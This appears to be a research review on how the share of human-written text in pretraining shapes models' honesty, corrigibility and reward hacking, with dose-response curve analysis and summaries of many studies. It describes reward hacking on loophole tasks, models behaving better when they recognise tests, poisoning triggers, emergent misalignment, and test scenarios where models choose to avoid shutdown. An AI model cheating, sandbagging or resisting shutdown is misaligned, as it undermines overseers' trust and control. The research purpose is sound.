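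A single measurement before reinforcement learning won't show how much a model will cheat later. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with loopholes. They define the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half of a model's attempts are hacks. Some models that cheated more at the start reached this point later than models that cheated less.

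This happens because reinforcement learning can only strengthen a cheat once the model has produced it, and the cheat then competes with honest solutions. If a cheat occurs in one attempt in a thousand, it has a 1.6% chance of appearing in 16 attempts at a problem and a 6.2% chance in 64. Deng and colleagues found that more attempts per problem could make cheating start earlier. Cheating also tended to start earlier when models were given the easy problems first, perhaps because few honest solutions were left to compete with cheats by the time the models reached the hard problems. The learning rate also affected when cheating started, and runs with the same settings still differed by chance.

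Deng's team built a simulator that learns from a few small runs how each outcome changes the chance of cheating on other problems. It predicted the median onset for new settings with a typical error of 11%. Using five real runs to predict five others with the same settings gave an error of 24%, so even a sweep with five runs at each share of human text could easily miss a modest difference in onset.

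Every model in the sweep should get the same problems in the same order, with the same number of attempts. The researchers should record the initial hacking rate, the onset and the final rate. When a run's hacking rate never reaches 50%, Deng and colleagues record the last step as the onset, which makes a model that would never have cheated look like one that began at the end. A sweep should instead treat the onset as censored, meaning that it had not happened by the last step and its timing is unknown, as medical trials do for the deaths of patients who are still alive when the trial ends.

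For larger models, an agent test can resemble real work more closely. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, such as test examples that nearly duplicate the training examples. A model can take the shortcut and report an impressive result, or do the work properly.

### Recognized tests and stated choices

A model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other language models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The estimates for benchmark tasks averaged at least 0.92 even before the shutdown request. Those for recordings of real developers averaged 0.43 before the request and 0.79 after it, about the same as for genuine transcripts from a separate collection. Recorded work is therefore better material for a sweep than invented scenarios, although these estimates don't show whether the tested models recognized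 a test.

This is a particular problem when the human share varies, because models learn about AI safety tests from human text. A model trained on plenty of human text might recognize a shutdown test and behave well for that reason, while a model trained on code might not. In the plot, human text would then appear to improve safety when it had only made models better at recognizing tests. Removing discussion of AI from all the pretraining data, as the main sweep should do anyway, reduces this risk. The laboratory could also ask each model to sort tests from real conversations and check whether the models that do this best also behave best.

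A model can also say it would do one thing and then do another. Migliarini and colleagues designed their two-role test because post-training can teach a model to deny wanting to survive without changing its decisions. The scenarios that Tice and colleagues used have the same limitation, since the model gives up nothing by choosing an action from a list. Where a model is capable enough, the laboratory should present the same situation as a question and as a task. For instance, it could ask whether a programmer should edit a failing test, and then give the model a hard problem and a test that it can edit. If more human text improves the model's answer but not its behaviour, the model has learned what people approve of but has not become less likely to cheat.

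## What would each shape of curve show?

Once every model has a score for, say, honesty, researchers can plot the scores against the human share. This gives a dose-response curve like those from drug trials. Let h be the human share and S(h) the safety score, both running from 0 to 1. The simplest relationship is a straight line, S(h) = h. Pharmacologists often use a more flexible formula, the Hill equation:

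S(h) = h^n ÷ (h^n + k^n)

Here k is the share at which the score reaches 0.5, and n sets how sharply the score rises around that point. The human share has to grow by a factor of 81^(1/n) for the score to rise from 0.1 to 0.9. When n is 1, that factor is 81, and the result is a saturating curve, in which the score rises fastest at the start and then slowly approaches a plateau. When n is 4, the factor is only 3, and k acts as a threshold. The score stays close to zero at low shares, rises steeply around k and then levels off.

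The table gives scores out of 100 for one example of each shape.

| Human share | Linear | Saturating (k = 0.05, n = 1) | Threshold (k = 0.3, n = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 67 | 1 |
| 30% | 30 | 86 | 50 |
| 60% | 60 | 92 | 94 |
| 100% | 100 | 95 | 99 |

Between 60 and 100%, the saturating curve rises by 3 points and the threshold curve by 5, a difference that chance variation between runs could easily hide. At 10%, the two curves are about 65 points apart. At 3%, the three formulas give 3, 38 and 0. Telling the shapes apart therefore requires tests at low human shares, and a company that had tested only shares above 60% could not tell whether 10% was safe.

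Real scores rarely start at 0 or end at 100, so a fitted curve needs two more numbers:

S(h) = L + (U − L) × h^n ÷ (h^n + k^n)

L is the score with no human text and U is the level the curve approaches. This version can closely approximate a straight line. With L = 0, n = 1 and k = 5, the scores at human shares of 10, 30 and 60% are 12, 34 and 64% of the score at 100%. A line that looks straight may therefore be the early part of a saturating curve whose plateau lies beyond 100% human text.

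### If human text makes models safer

A linear rise would mean that removing any of the human text makes the model less safe, and that going from 100 to 90% reduces safety as much as going from 20 to 10%. Perhaps safety depends on thousands of situations scattered through the text, each teaching the model a little about how decent people behave. But in a substitution sweep the share of replacement data is always 1 − h, so harm from that data, such as examples of cheating in machine-written code, would produce the same line. The runs that remove human text without replacing it would help distinguish these explanations.

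If the curve saturates, a small share of human text is enough. One would expect this if human text mainly supplies basic concepts such as cruelty and promise-keeping. Developers could replace most of their human text but would have to protect the rest. In the table's example, cutting the share from 100% to 30% lowers the score by less than 10 points, while cutting it from 10% to zero lowers it by 67.

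Something similar seems to hold for capability. In *It's All Training*, a model trained on web text trailed one of the same size trained on the Wikipedia-based synthetic text by double digits, even after post-training. But a plateau could also mean that the replacement text carries over what people wrote. Data from cellular automata can't do this, so a plateau that appears with paraphrases but not with cellular automata would suggest this explanation. A plateau could also appear because the shared post-training raises every model to a similar level.

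A threshold would mean that a model needs a minimum of human text, and that failure below it may be abrupt. This is the most dangerous shape for developers. In the example, a company could cut the human share to 60% with hardly any loss, be encouraged to cut further, and lose half of the safety score by 30%. The rival explanation is that weak models can't learn from the example conversations in post-training, and correcting for misunderstood test questions wouldn't rule this out. If this explanation is right, all three dispositions should collapse at about the same share as the reading scores. If corrigibility collapsed at 30% while reading held up until 5%, poor comprehension would be an unlikely cause.

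### Thresholds in what models learn

Varying a data mixture can produce abrupt thresholds. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) invented hundreds of thousands of people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. They mixed biographies of these people into web text, then tested whether models could complete a sentence with the right detail. Models with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 10 to 25% of the data, and their accuracy began to rise steadily only above 30%. Models with 410 million parameters, trained on biographies of four times as many people, had near-zero accuracy at 30% and reached 80% accuracy at 40%.

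The proposed explanation is limited capacity. A small network can't store everything, and training favours whatever reduces the total prediction error most for the room it takes up. While the biographies are rare, the patterns of ordinary web text reduce the error more. Once the biographies pass a certain share, they become the better use of capacity. According to the theory, the threshold share r falls as the model's size M grows:

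r ∝ 1 ÷ (p × M^(α + 1))

Here p is how often each fact appears in the biographies, and α describes how quickly models get better at predicting web text as they get larger. The theory predicted an exponent of about 1.28 for M, and the experiments gave 1.15.

If safety followed the same law, a threshold at a 10% human share in a model with 1 billion parameters would fall to about 1% in a model with 6.9 billion. A sweep on small models could therefore reveal a threshold that hardly matters for commercial models, and any follow-up on larger models would have to test very low human shares to find it again.

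Dispositions may not show as clear a threshold as the facts in the invented biographies, though. Those biographies all have the same form, so they become worth learning at about the same point. Gu and colleagues expect less obvious thresholds in varied material such as Wikipedia, where some things are much harder to learn than others. Human text as a whole is even more varied, so a smooth curve for honesty could be the sum of many small thresholds, one for each situation in which a person might lie.

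The formula also suggests why different dispositions could have different curves. Suppose a model needs as many examples to learn honesty as to learn corrigibility (accepting correction), but examples of honesty are ten times as common in human text. If a 3% human share is enough for honesty, corrigibility would need 30%. This is speculative, but Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that each trait they traced emerged at its own point in pretraining.

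### Flat, falling and humped curves

A flat curve would suggest that the share of human text doesn't affect safety, so developers could replace human text without making their models less safe. It could also mean that post-training evened out the differences or, if the positive control also fails, that the tests were insensitive. A flat curve wouldn't show that the models are safe, because they could all score equally badly.

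Even a test that usually works can miss a problem if its questions are asked in the wrong setting. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of helpful conversations and insecure code. On standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time at every share of insecure code up to 90%. When the researchers told it to format its answers as a Python string, which made the questions resemble the coding data, the rate rose to 22% for the model trained on 20% insecure code and 25% for the one trained on 90%. The corresponding rates for GPT-4.1 were 31% and 43%.

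In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. These experiments used deliberately harmful data in fine-tuning, so they are weak evidence about the effect of human text in pretraining. But they are a good reason to ask some of the sweep's questions in the style of each kind of replacement data, such as a comment in a program or an encyclopedia entry.

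If safety falls as the human share rises, replacing human text would make models safer. An obvious possible cause is that models learn human vices from the text. But the improvement could instead come from something in the replacement text, especially if a polite assistant wrote it. In that case, safety should improve when paraphrases replace the human text, but not when cellular automata data does. A model that has read more human text may also be better at lying and cheating when a test gives it an incentive to do so.

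A humped curve, with its best score in the middle, would suggest that human and replacement data each supply something the other lacks. Capability curves often have this shape. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) found that the best share of synthetic text in a trillion-token run was about 12.5% for a model with three billion parameters and 25% for one with six billion. A developer therefore can't assume that the best mixture for a small model is the best for a large one. For the larger model, 25% was the highest share tested, so the best share could be higher.

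A curve can also dip in the middle because skill and willingness change in opposite directions. Suppose that h is the human share of the training text, and that a model's ability to cheat equals h while its willingness to cheat equals 1 − h. The rate of successful cheating is then h × (1 − h), which is 9% at a human share of 10%, 24% at 60% and zero at 100%. The models in the middle cheat the most, even though willingness falls steadily as the human share rises. Because they really do cheat, a developer should take this cheating seriously whatever its cause.

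Researchers should plot each disposition separately. If honesty rose from 40 to 80 as the human share increased and corrigibility fell from 80 to 40, a safety score that averaged the two could stay at 60 throughout. Individual questions can differ just as much. In the experiments with insecure code, Dubiński and colleagues found that average misalignment on the Python-style questions rose steadily with the share of bad code, but on some questions it peaked at an intermediate share, and on others it appeared suddenly past a certain share. To check whether this was noise, they trained six models at each of three shares, and the difference between peak and trough was too large to be explained that way.

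### Share or amount?

A model might need a certain number of human tokens rather than a certain share. OLMo-3's "evil" direction levelled off at 12 billion tokens of human text. If that many were also enough for honesty, the plateau would begin at a human share of 2.4% in a 500-billion-token run, but at 0.2% in a 6-trillion-token run. A commercial developer who applied the 2.4% figure to the longer run would keep twelve times as much human text as necessary. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because if the share is what matters, a developer who kept only 12 billion human tokens in the longer run would be far below the safe level.

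Researchers could test whether the share or the amount of human text matters by running the sweep at two lengths, perhaps 20 and 100 billion tokens. If the share matters, models with a 10% human share should score about the same at both lengths. If the amount matters, the 10% model from the short run should score about the same as the 2% model from the long run, because both were trained on two billion tokens of human text.

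Existing evidence is mixed on whether the share of a kind of text matters more than its absolute amount. When Gu and colleagues kept biographies at 20% of the data and extended training to 512 billion tokens, the smaller model saw each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost nothing, so repetition didn't make up for a low share. But *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 malicious documents could make models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters write gibberish after a trigger phrase, even though the largest models read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. One possible reason for the difference is that a single trigger takes up far less of a model's capacity than hundreds of thousands of biographies. A broad disposition such as honesty could resemble either case.

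Timing may also matter. The moral comments that Minder and colleagues added to pretraining improved models' choices in moral dilemmas only when they were included from the start. But Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their documents about well-behaved AI by adding them only in the final tenth of training. The two studies used different material and different tests, so both results could be right.

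In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) found that early data had a lasting effect on models with up to a billion parameters. Some models spent the first half of training on code, maths, German or Finnish, and all spent the second half mainly on English. At the end, the models that hadn't started with English were worse at predicting it, though they had also trained on less English overall. Mixing in some of the later material from the start reduced the problem. In simple classification tasks, the smallest models needed this material in 20 to 30% of training steps, while larger ones needed little or none.

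Because the sweep spreads human text evenly through training, its curve may not apply to developers who save their best text for the end.

### False shapes

Scoring can turn a gradual improvement into a threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a pass rate as

A = P(Z > τ)

where Z is an underlying score, τ is the pass mark and A is the probability of passing. Suppose that a model passes an honesty test only if it answers ten questions in a row honestly. Its chance of giving an honest answer to any one question is 70% at a human share of 10%, then 80% at 30%, 90% at 60% and 99% at 100%. If the answers are independent, the pass rates are 3, 11, 35 and 90%, so a steady rise in honesty looks like a late surge.

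According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Schaeffer and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the sudden appearance of new abilities in larger models might be an artifact of all-or-nothing scoring. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that tipping points remained when researchers measured the probability a model gave to the right answer. The thresholds for invented biographies also remained when Gu and colleagues measured prediction error instead of accuracy. A sweep should therefore report the probability of an honest answer alongside the pass rate, because a threshold that appears in both is more likely to be real.

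Averaging over seeds can do the opposite and hide a threshold. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a model with 500 million parameters, reset part of it to random values, and retrained it on mixtures of news and multiple-choice exam questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% exam questions, most of the models scored close to zero because they couldn't handle the format. With more than 20%, all of them could handle it. At 10%, the models split into two groups, one near zero and the other at or above the 25% that guessing would give. The average at 10% therefore describes hardly any of the models, and a developer who trained just one could get a model from either group by chance.

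The split remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error. In another task, average accuracy fell over part of the range of model sizes because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving. A hump in the average can therefore come from a change in how likely runs are to succeed.

Abrupt jumps at different points can also average out to a smooth line. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared suddenly in each run that learned it, but at different times, and some of the smaller models never learned it. If honesty jumped at a different human share for each seed, the average across seeds could look linear even though the change was abrupt for each one.

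Researchers should plot every run as a separate dot, though three seeds may still be too few to reveal a split. If half of all models trained at some share of human text are honest and half are not, all three seeds will land in the same group a quarter of the time. With ten seeds, the chance is 0.2%. For a billion-parameter model, seven extra seeds at the steepest part of the curve would take roughly 740 chip-hours.

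Fitting separate lines on either side of a suspected threshold can create the appearance of one, because the two lines will almost never meet exactly. Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026) addressed this problem in *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*, which tested a theory of how children learn grammar. The theory predicts that a learner can pick up a rule from N examples only if no more than N ÷ ln N of them are exceptions. For 16 examples the limit is 5.8, and in an earlier experiment 14-month-old infants learned a rule with five exceptions but not with six. In small language models, accuracy declined gradually as exceptions increased, and none of the drops at the predicted limit was statistically significant. A sweep could also test whether the change at a suspected threshold is statistically significant, as long as the researchers name the threshold before they see the results.

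A logarithmic axis for the human share can mislead in a similar way. Shares of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100% are almost evenly spaced on it. If the scores are also 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100, the relationship is linear, but the curve looks flat at first and then rises steeply. A saturating curve can look S-shaped, like a threshold. A logarithmic axis also can't show zero, so the report should include a plot with an ordinary axis too.

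A curve can level off because the test is too easy. If every model with more than 30% human text answers all the questions correctly, the curve is flat above 30% even if honesty continues to improve. Harder questions can reveal that improvement. When Minder and colleagues tested how well models followed a written set of principles, early comments had a larger advantage on the hard questions than on the full test.

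### Models trained on no language at all

Extending a fitted curve to a human share of zero does not show how safe a model trained only on telescope images or factory sensor data would be. The two simple formulas are written so that the score at that point is zero, whatever the experiment finds. In the fuller version, L comes from the sweep's own 0% models, which were trained on paraphrases, code or cellular automata and then briefly on English. L may differ between these kinds of replacement data, and none of its values has to match the value for telescope images.

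Some models have no safety score. *PRiSE-EEG* (2026) describes a model pretrained on up to 28,000 hours of recordings of electrical activity in the brain. Its accuracy at classifying these signals rose smoothly and predictably with its size. But it only classifies signals and can't lie or understand a request to shut down, so it has no score for honesty or corrigibility. Recording the missing scores as zero would make it look dangerous, while measuring honesty by counting lies would make it look perfectly honest.

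If a developer used reinforcement learning to make a sensor model pursue a goal, the model's behaviour would depend heavily on the reward, which is the same for every model in the sweep. Researchers would have to test such systems directly, with tasks that need no language. For example, they could train several controllers for a simulated drone on sensor data alone and see whether any learn to stay out of range of the operator's off switch.

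## What do existing experiments suggest?

A search up to early December 2026 found no published experiment that varies the share of human text in pretraining and measures the effect on corrigibility, honesty and reward hacking. The closest experiments vary something else, such as the subject of a small part of the pretraining text, who or what wrote the fine-tuning examples, or how closely a driving program must imitate human drivers. Several measure a general tendency to choose harmful actions, which does not separate corrigibility from honesty. None measures reward hacking, for which the best evidence is still the arithmetic game experiment by Khalifa and colleagues.

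### One per cent of the text

Tice and colleagues come closest to testing this, because they pretrained whole models and then tested their choices. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on articles, podcasts and textbook chapters about AI safety. Each question offers two actions, and the misaligned one always has some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI behaves well in a similar situation and about as many in which it behaves badly. The 1,503 textbook questions had no matching documents, so they can be used to test whether an effect carries over to new situations.

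The first of the four models trained on ordinary web text, and the second on web text without most discussion of AI. The other two trained on ordinary web text plus about 1% synthetic documents. These documents described misaligned AI systems for one model and aligned systems for the other. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training | Textbook questions after post-training |
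|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 | 35 | 29 |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 | 31 | 25 |
| Misaligned-AI documents added | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 |
| Aligned-AI documents added | 9 | 6 | 13 | 10 |

Adding 1% synthetic text about well-behaved AI lowered the base model's score by 36 points. Removing the discussion of AI, which was about 9% of the data, lowered it by only 14 points. Even that removal hardly changed the human share, because the researchers replaced the removed text with other web pages. All four models have human shares of roughly 99 or 100%, but their scores range from 9 to 51%.

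Confusion probably doesn't explain the drop after filtering, since guessing would have pushed the filtered model's score up towards 50%. The ordinary model's 45% is harder to interpret. That model was the most inclined to choose an answer by its position, which suggests some guessing, and the researchers took it from an earlier project instead of training it alongside the others. They also trained only one model per condition, and the model trained with misaligned-AI documents showed a large, unexplained fall in misalignment early in the last stage of pretraining, although the share of those documents stayed the same.

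The aligned documents also resemble the test, and Tice and colleagues concede that this similarity may be the main reason for their effect. The textbook questions only partly address this concern. They had no matching documents, but the same model wrote them in the same format and on the same kinds of risk. The researchers ran a better check by adding stories with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. The stories worked far less well than the documents about specific risks, although one story collection contained more tokens. Much of fiction is scenery and plot, and a small model may not connect a loyal companion on a raft with a decision about its own successor. Still, if good characters were enough to make a model safe, the stories should have helped more.

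Post-training changed the order of the models. The model trained on text about misaligned AI went from the worst score to the second best, ahead of the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure made the bad behaviour easier to remove in post-training. Li and colleagues similarly found that training on 4chan text made it easier to steer a model away from toxicity. Testing only base models could therefore give the wrong ranking of data mixtures for the finished assistants. The ordinary model's 35% also isn't a fixed consequence of training on human text, since two other open models of about the same size, OLMo-2 and OLMo-3, scored 17% and 15% after their own developers' post-training.

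The amount of synthetic text mattered less than one might expect. In another run, the researchers added 500 million tokens of aligned documents at the end of pretraining, less than 0.1% of all the text the model had trained on. Misaligned choices fell to 1% in the base model and were at 15% after post-training. Spreading eleven times as many tokens throughout training gave 9% in the base model and 13% after post-training. A curve that plots safety against a share of the data would not show this, because the two models differ mainly in when they were trained on the documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* follows up on this work.

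### Comments throughout pretraining

Minder and colleagues also left nearly all of the human text in place when they added first-person comments, based on a written set of principles, to about a tenth of the documents. The commented documents were harmful text amounting to 5.5% of the tokens and an equal amount of harmless text. The comments averaged 53 tokens and added 0.55% to the data. A special token marked the change of speaker and later introduced the assistant in post-training.

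The comparison of early and late comments is unusually careful because both models learned from exactly the same tokens in a different order. The model with late comments first trained on the documents without them. In the last stage of pretraining, it processed the selected documents again with the comments added, but learned only from the comments.

In one of the test dilemmas, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug. It can report them, or hide them so that patients keep getting the drug, which the test counts as deception. In the larger models, early comments reduced such risky choices by 18 percentage points compared with no comments and by 19 points compared with late comments, so late comments had almost no effect on this outcome. In the smaller models, early comments reduced risky choices by only about 2 points compared with no comments.

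The benefit was greater in the larger models, but they were also trained on five times as much text, so size may not be the reason. Results from two scales with a single random seed also can't establish a trend.

This result appears to conflict less with the success of Tice's late documents when both are measured in finished assistants. In those assistants, Tice's documents reduced misaligned choices to 24% when they appeared only in the last tenth of pretraining, and to 13% when they appeared throughout. But the model trained on them throughout also saw more of them, and the run with documents at the very end did nearly as well. Early exposure may therefore help without being essential.

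Minder and colleagues tested several other kinds of machine-written comment in the smaller models. Third-person comments and plain summaries were hardly better than ordinary pretraining at teaching the principles. A machine wrote these too, so machine authorship can't explain why the first-person comments worked. The important factor seems to be a speaker with consistent views, as the persona selection model predicts. Leaving out the harmful documents also didn't improve results on the moral dilemmas. That counts a little against the theory that models behave badly because they read about human cruelty, although the documents left out were only 5.5% of the data and a small part of what people have written about cruelty.

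Most of the benefit in moral dilemmas disappeared when the post-training answers came unaltered from public datasets and so lacked the first-person remarks about the principles that the comments contained. Some of what the models learned in pretraining did carry over to the assistant without post-training examples of it. When the researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular principle, the model with early comments still cited that principle about a fifth as often as usual, while the ordinary model never cited it.

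This could bias the sweep if one language model writes both the replacement text and the post-training conversations. The models with a low human share would then be trained on a lot of text in the style of the conversations, and the all-human model on none. The same post-training could work better on the models with little human text, which would make human text look harmful. A laboratory could avoid this by using conversations from a different source, or by repeating the post-training with answers that people wrote.

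Minder's team also measured a dose-response curve for a different ingredient, the share of safety examples in post-training. They varied this share from 0 to 60% while holding the total number of examples fixed. The success rate of jailbreaks dropped sharply as soon as they included some safety examples and changed little beyond 5%, but choices in moral dilemmas hardly changed at any share.

### Is it the author or the format?

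Both of these pretraining experiments made models safer with machine-written text, and nobody tested whether the same content written by a person would have worked as well. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared human and machine text more directly, but only in fine-tuning. It studied emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on insecure code or bad medical advice makes a model broadly malicious.

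Researchers took four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters and looked for internal features that became stronger during fine-tuning on bad advice. To test whether a feature affected behavior, they artificially strengthened it in a well-behaved model. Strengthening one feature in Google's Gemma 3 made 62% of the answers misaligned, whereas fine-tuning on bad advice had never produced more than 35%. They then ranked a million web pages by how strongly the pages activated each feature. Pages near the top included stories about villains, accounts of abuse and domination, sarcastic political blogs, and fan pages about fictional characters.

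This suggests, but doesn't prove, that a model's malicious characters come from human writing. The models' developers have not published their pretraining data, so the researchers had to search a similar collection. The model also may not have learned a feature from the pages that activate it.

If language models learn to imitate villains from human writing, training them on more of it might make them misbehave more. To test this, Vetter's team took 1,000 human-written pages chosen for a particular feature and had a language model write a question that each page could answer. Another model, GPT-4o mini, tidied the pages while keeping their content and tone. For a second dataset, GPT-4o mini used each page only as a starting point for a new question and answer. At the same settings, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 4.6% of the time after training on the human pages and 10.4% after training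 on the synthetic pairs.

Incoherent answers can't count as misaligned, which complicates the comparison. After training on the human pages, 32% of Gemma 3's answers were incoherent, compared with 10% after the synthetic pairs. Among coherent answers alone, 6.7% were misaligned after the human pages and 11.5% after the synthetic pairs, so the gap shrinks but remains. For the older Gemma 2, excluding incoherent answers reverses the order. Among all its answers, 2.3% were misaligned after the human pages and 6.3% after the synthetic pairs. Among coherent answers, the rates were 8.6% and 7.5%. The human pages did not reliably produce a malicious assistant, but 73% of Gemma 2's answers after them were incoherent, which left too few coherent answers to establish which training data led to more misalignment in that model.

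The content of the pages also contributed. Synthetic pairs based on random web pages made Gemma 3 misaligned 4.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% for pairs based on villainous pages. Vetter and colleagues conclude that content accounts for more of the effect than the form of the examples. That fits the Gemma 3 results, but in Gemma 2 the rates were 3.8% for random pages and 6.3% for villainous ones, so pairs based on random pages were enough to produce more than half of the effect.

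The larger uncertainty is whether the synthetic pairs worked because of their author or their format. GPT-4o mini's answers sound like an assistant's replies, whereas the human text still reads like blog posts, even after being tidied and paired with questions. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need people to answer the same questions in a villain's voice. If those answers also turned the model malicious, format would be the explanation. Villainous human text might still be harmful in pretraining, even though it failed to turn the model malicious in fine-tuning, because pretraining presents nearly all text as documents.

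*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* compared the effects of fine-tuning two sizes of Llama on answers written by people and answers written by language models. The answers were harmless, responded to the same set of questions, and had the same format. Both kinds weakened the models' refusal of harmful requests. Models trained on human answers often gave poor-quality harmful responses, while those trained on machine answers could still write good ones, which are more useful to an attacker.

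Authorship had a clearer effect on self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own writing. On a scale where zero means no preference, the smaller Llama's score fell from 0.26 to −0.01 with human answers, but only to between 0.16 and 0.19 with machine answers. The larger Llama's score fell from 0.24 to 0.06 with human answers and to between 0.12 and 0.18 with machine answers. This is the best evidence so far that the author of a text can change a model's behaviour when the questions stay the same. But the human answers were also about a third as long and had a more varied vocabulary, so style could be the cause. The experiment also measured bias in a judge, not dishonesty in an assistant.

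Question-and-answer text doesn't always produce better scores than other formats. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to teach an eight-billion-parameter model compassion for animals, using only machine-written text. Training on reports and policy documents gave a score of 77% on their test, compared with 40% for questions and answers. The documents also supplied 27 times as many relevant tokens, which could explain the whole difference. The model that wrote the documents also graded the answers, which is a reason for caution given what *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* found about self-preference. A sweep should use a judge that wrote none of the training text.

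### A sweep of synthetic shares in fine-tuning

In *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pretrained Pythia models on five tasks, varying the synthetic share of the data from 0 to 50%. The models had 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and the team measured calibration as well as accuracy. This design resembles the sweep more closely, but only the fine-tuning data differed, since every model had already been pretrained on the same text.

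They report that up to 20% synthetic data does little harm, that performance drops significantly from 30%, and that calibration worsens before accuracy does. The last claim would matter most here, since it would mean that a model becomes overconfident while its answers still look fine. The evidence for it is inconsistent, because two tables give different accuracies for the 6.9-billion-parameter model on maths problems after one round of training with 30% synthetic data. One gives 19.3% and the other 23.8%, compared with 24.1% before this training. Calibration did worsen first if 23.8% is right, but both worsened together if 19.3% is right.

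The formula for a safe share of synthetic data has a similar problem:

safe share ≈ 12% + 3.5% × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

For the smallest model, the formula gives a safe share of 10.6%, but Du and colleagues report about 15%. For the largest, it gives 15.8%, but they report 27%. These differences are too large for the formula to fit the data.

Even with consistent numbers, the experiment would be weak evidence about the effect of authorship. The synthetic examples came from the model itself, and the researchers deliberately didn't check them. The model solves 24% of maths problems. If it was right about as often on problems it invented, a mixture with 30% synthetic data would contain about 23% wrong answers. Wrong answers written by people would presumably do harm too. The threshold between 20 and 30% synthetic data is therefore no guide to a safe share of human text in pretraining,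 especially where the aim is corrigibility.

### Learning to drive with and without people

Some of the best evidence comes from agents that use no language. They learn by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which an agent practises with copies of itself, and may develop habits that don't suit people. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues steered agents toward human play in Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and shifting alliances. According to Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, this approach made agents cooperate better with human partners.

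Driving has the same difficulty. A simulated car whose only reward is for reaching its destination has no reason to prefer one side of the road, and may drive very close to others because it expects them to react exactly as it would. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, first trained a model to imitate 30 minutes of human driving. They then trained new agents by self-play with a penalty for departing from that model:

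loss = (1 − λ) × self-play loss + λ × D(human model, agent)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when the agent gives a low probability to actions that are likely under the human model. λ sets how much the agent imitates people, from not at all at zero to exclusively at one. Even at λ = 0.06, the agents' paths were about 60% closer to those of the human drivers, while the share of agents that reached their destination fell by about one percentage point.

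The researchers also tested agents among recorded human drivers in 10,000 new traffic scenes. Without the pull, 67% of agents reached their destination and 27% collided. With it, 76% arrived and 15% collided. The model that only imitated people had a similar collision rate, 14%, but only 44% of its agents arrived, and they left the road more than twice as often as the agents with the pull. The arrival rate therefore follows a humped curve, with the combination above both extremes.

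The human data was also flawed. Replaying the recorded actions in the simulator sent cars off the road more than 12% of the time, because the researchers had to infer steering and acceleration from the cars' positions. Agents trained with the pull left the road only 2 to 4% of the time in familiar scenes. Reinforcement learning had corrected many of the mistakes while keeping much of the human style. If language models behave similarly, imperfect human examples could still be useful, provided that the reward penalizes their faults, but rewards for language models often fail to penalize a well-hidden lie.

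The 2024 experiment varied the strength of the pull but used a fixed amount of human driving data. Cornelisse and colleagues varied the amount, from none to 30 hours, and trained the agents on the equivalent of about 63 years of simulated driving. The table shows how the best agents did among recorded human drivers. An at-fault collision is one the agent caused. Recorded cars can't react, so they sometimes hit an agent from behind when it isn't at fault. The last column is for a separate program that learned mainly by imitation.

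| Human driving used | At-fault collisions, self-play (%) | All collisions, self-play (%) | Left the road, self-play (%) | At-fault collisions, imitation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0.6 | – |
| 10 minutes | 1.4 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 25.0 |
| 30 minutes | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 12.5 |
| 3 hours | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 6.9 |
| 30 hours | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 3.3 |

At-fault collisions fell with the first 30 minutes of human driving data, then nearly levelled off. The small rise at 30 hours is within the reported uncertainty. But total collisions rose with 10 minutes of human data before they fell, and agents trained with any human data left the road about twice as often as those trained with none. Judged only by how often agents left the road, human data would seem to make driving more dangerous.

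The program that learned mainly by imitation showed a very different pattern. Its at-fault collisions roughly halved with each increase in human data, but even with 52 days of human driving it still caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes. It needed human data to learn to drive, while the self-play agents needed it only to learn how people drive. A language model's need for human text might similarly depend on what the rest of its training teaches. If machine-written text already covers facts and reasoning, a small amount of human text could be enough to teach the model human habits.

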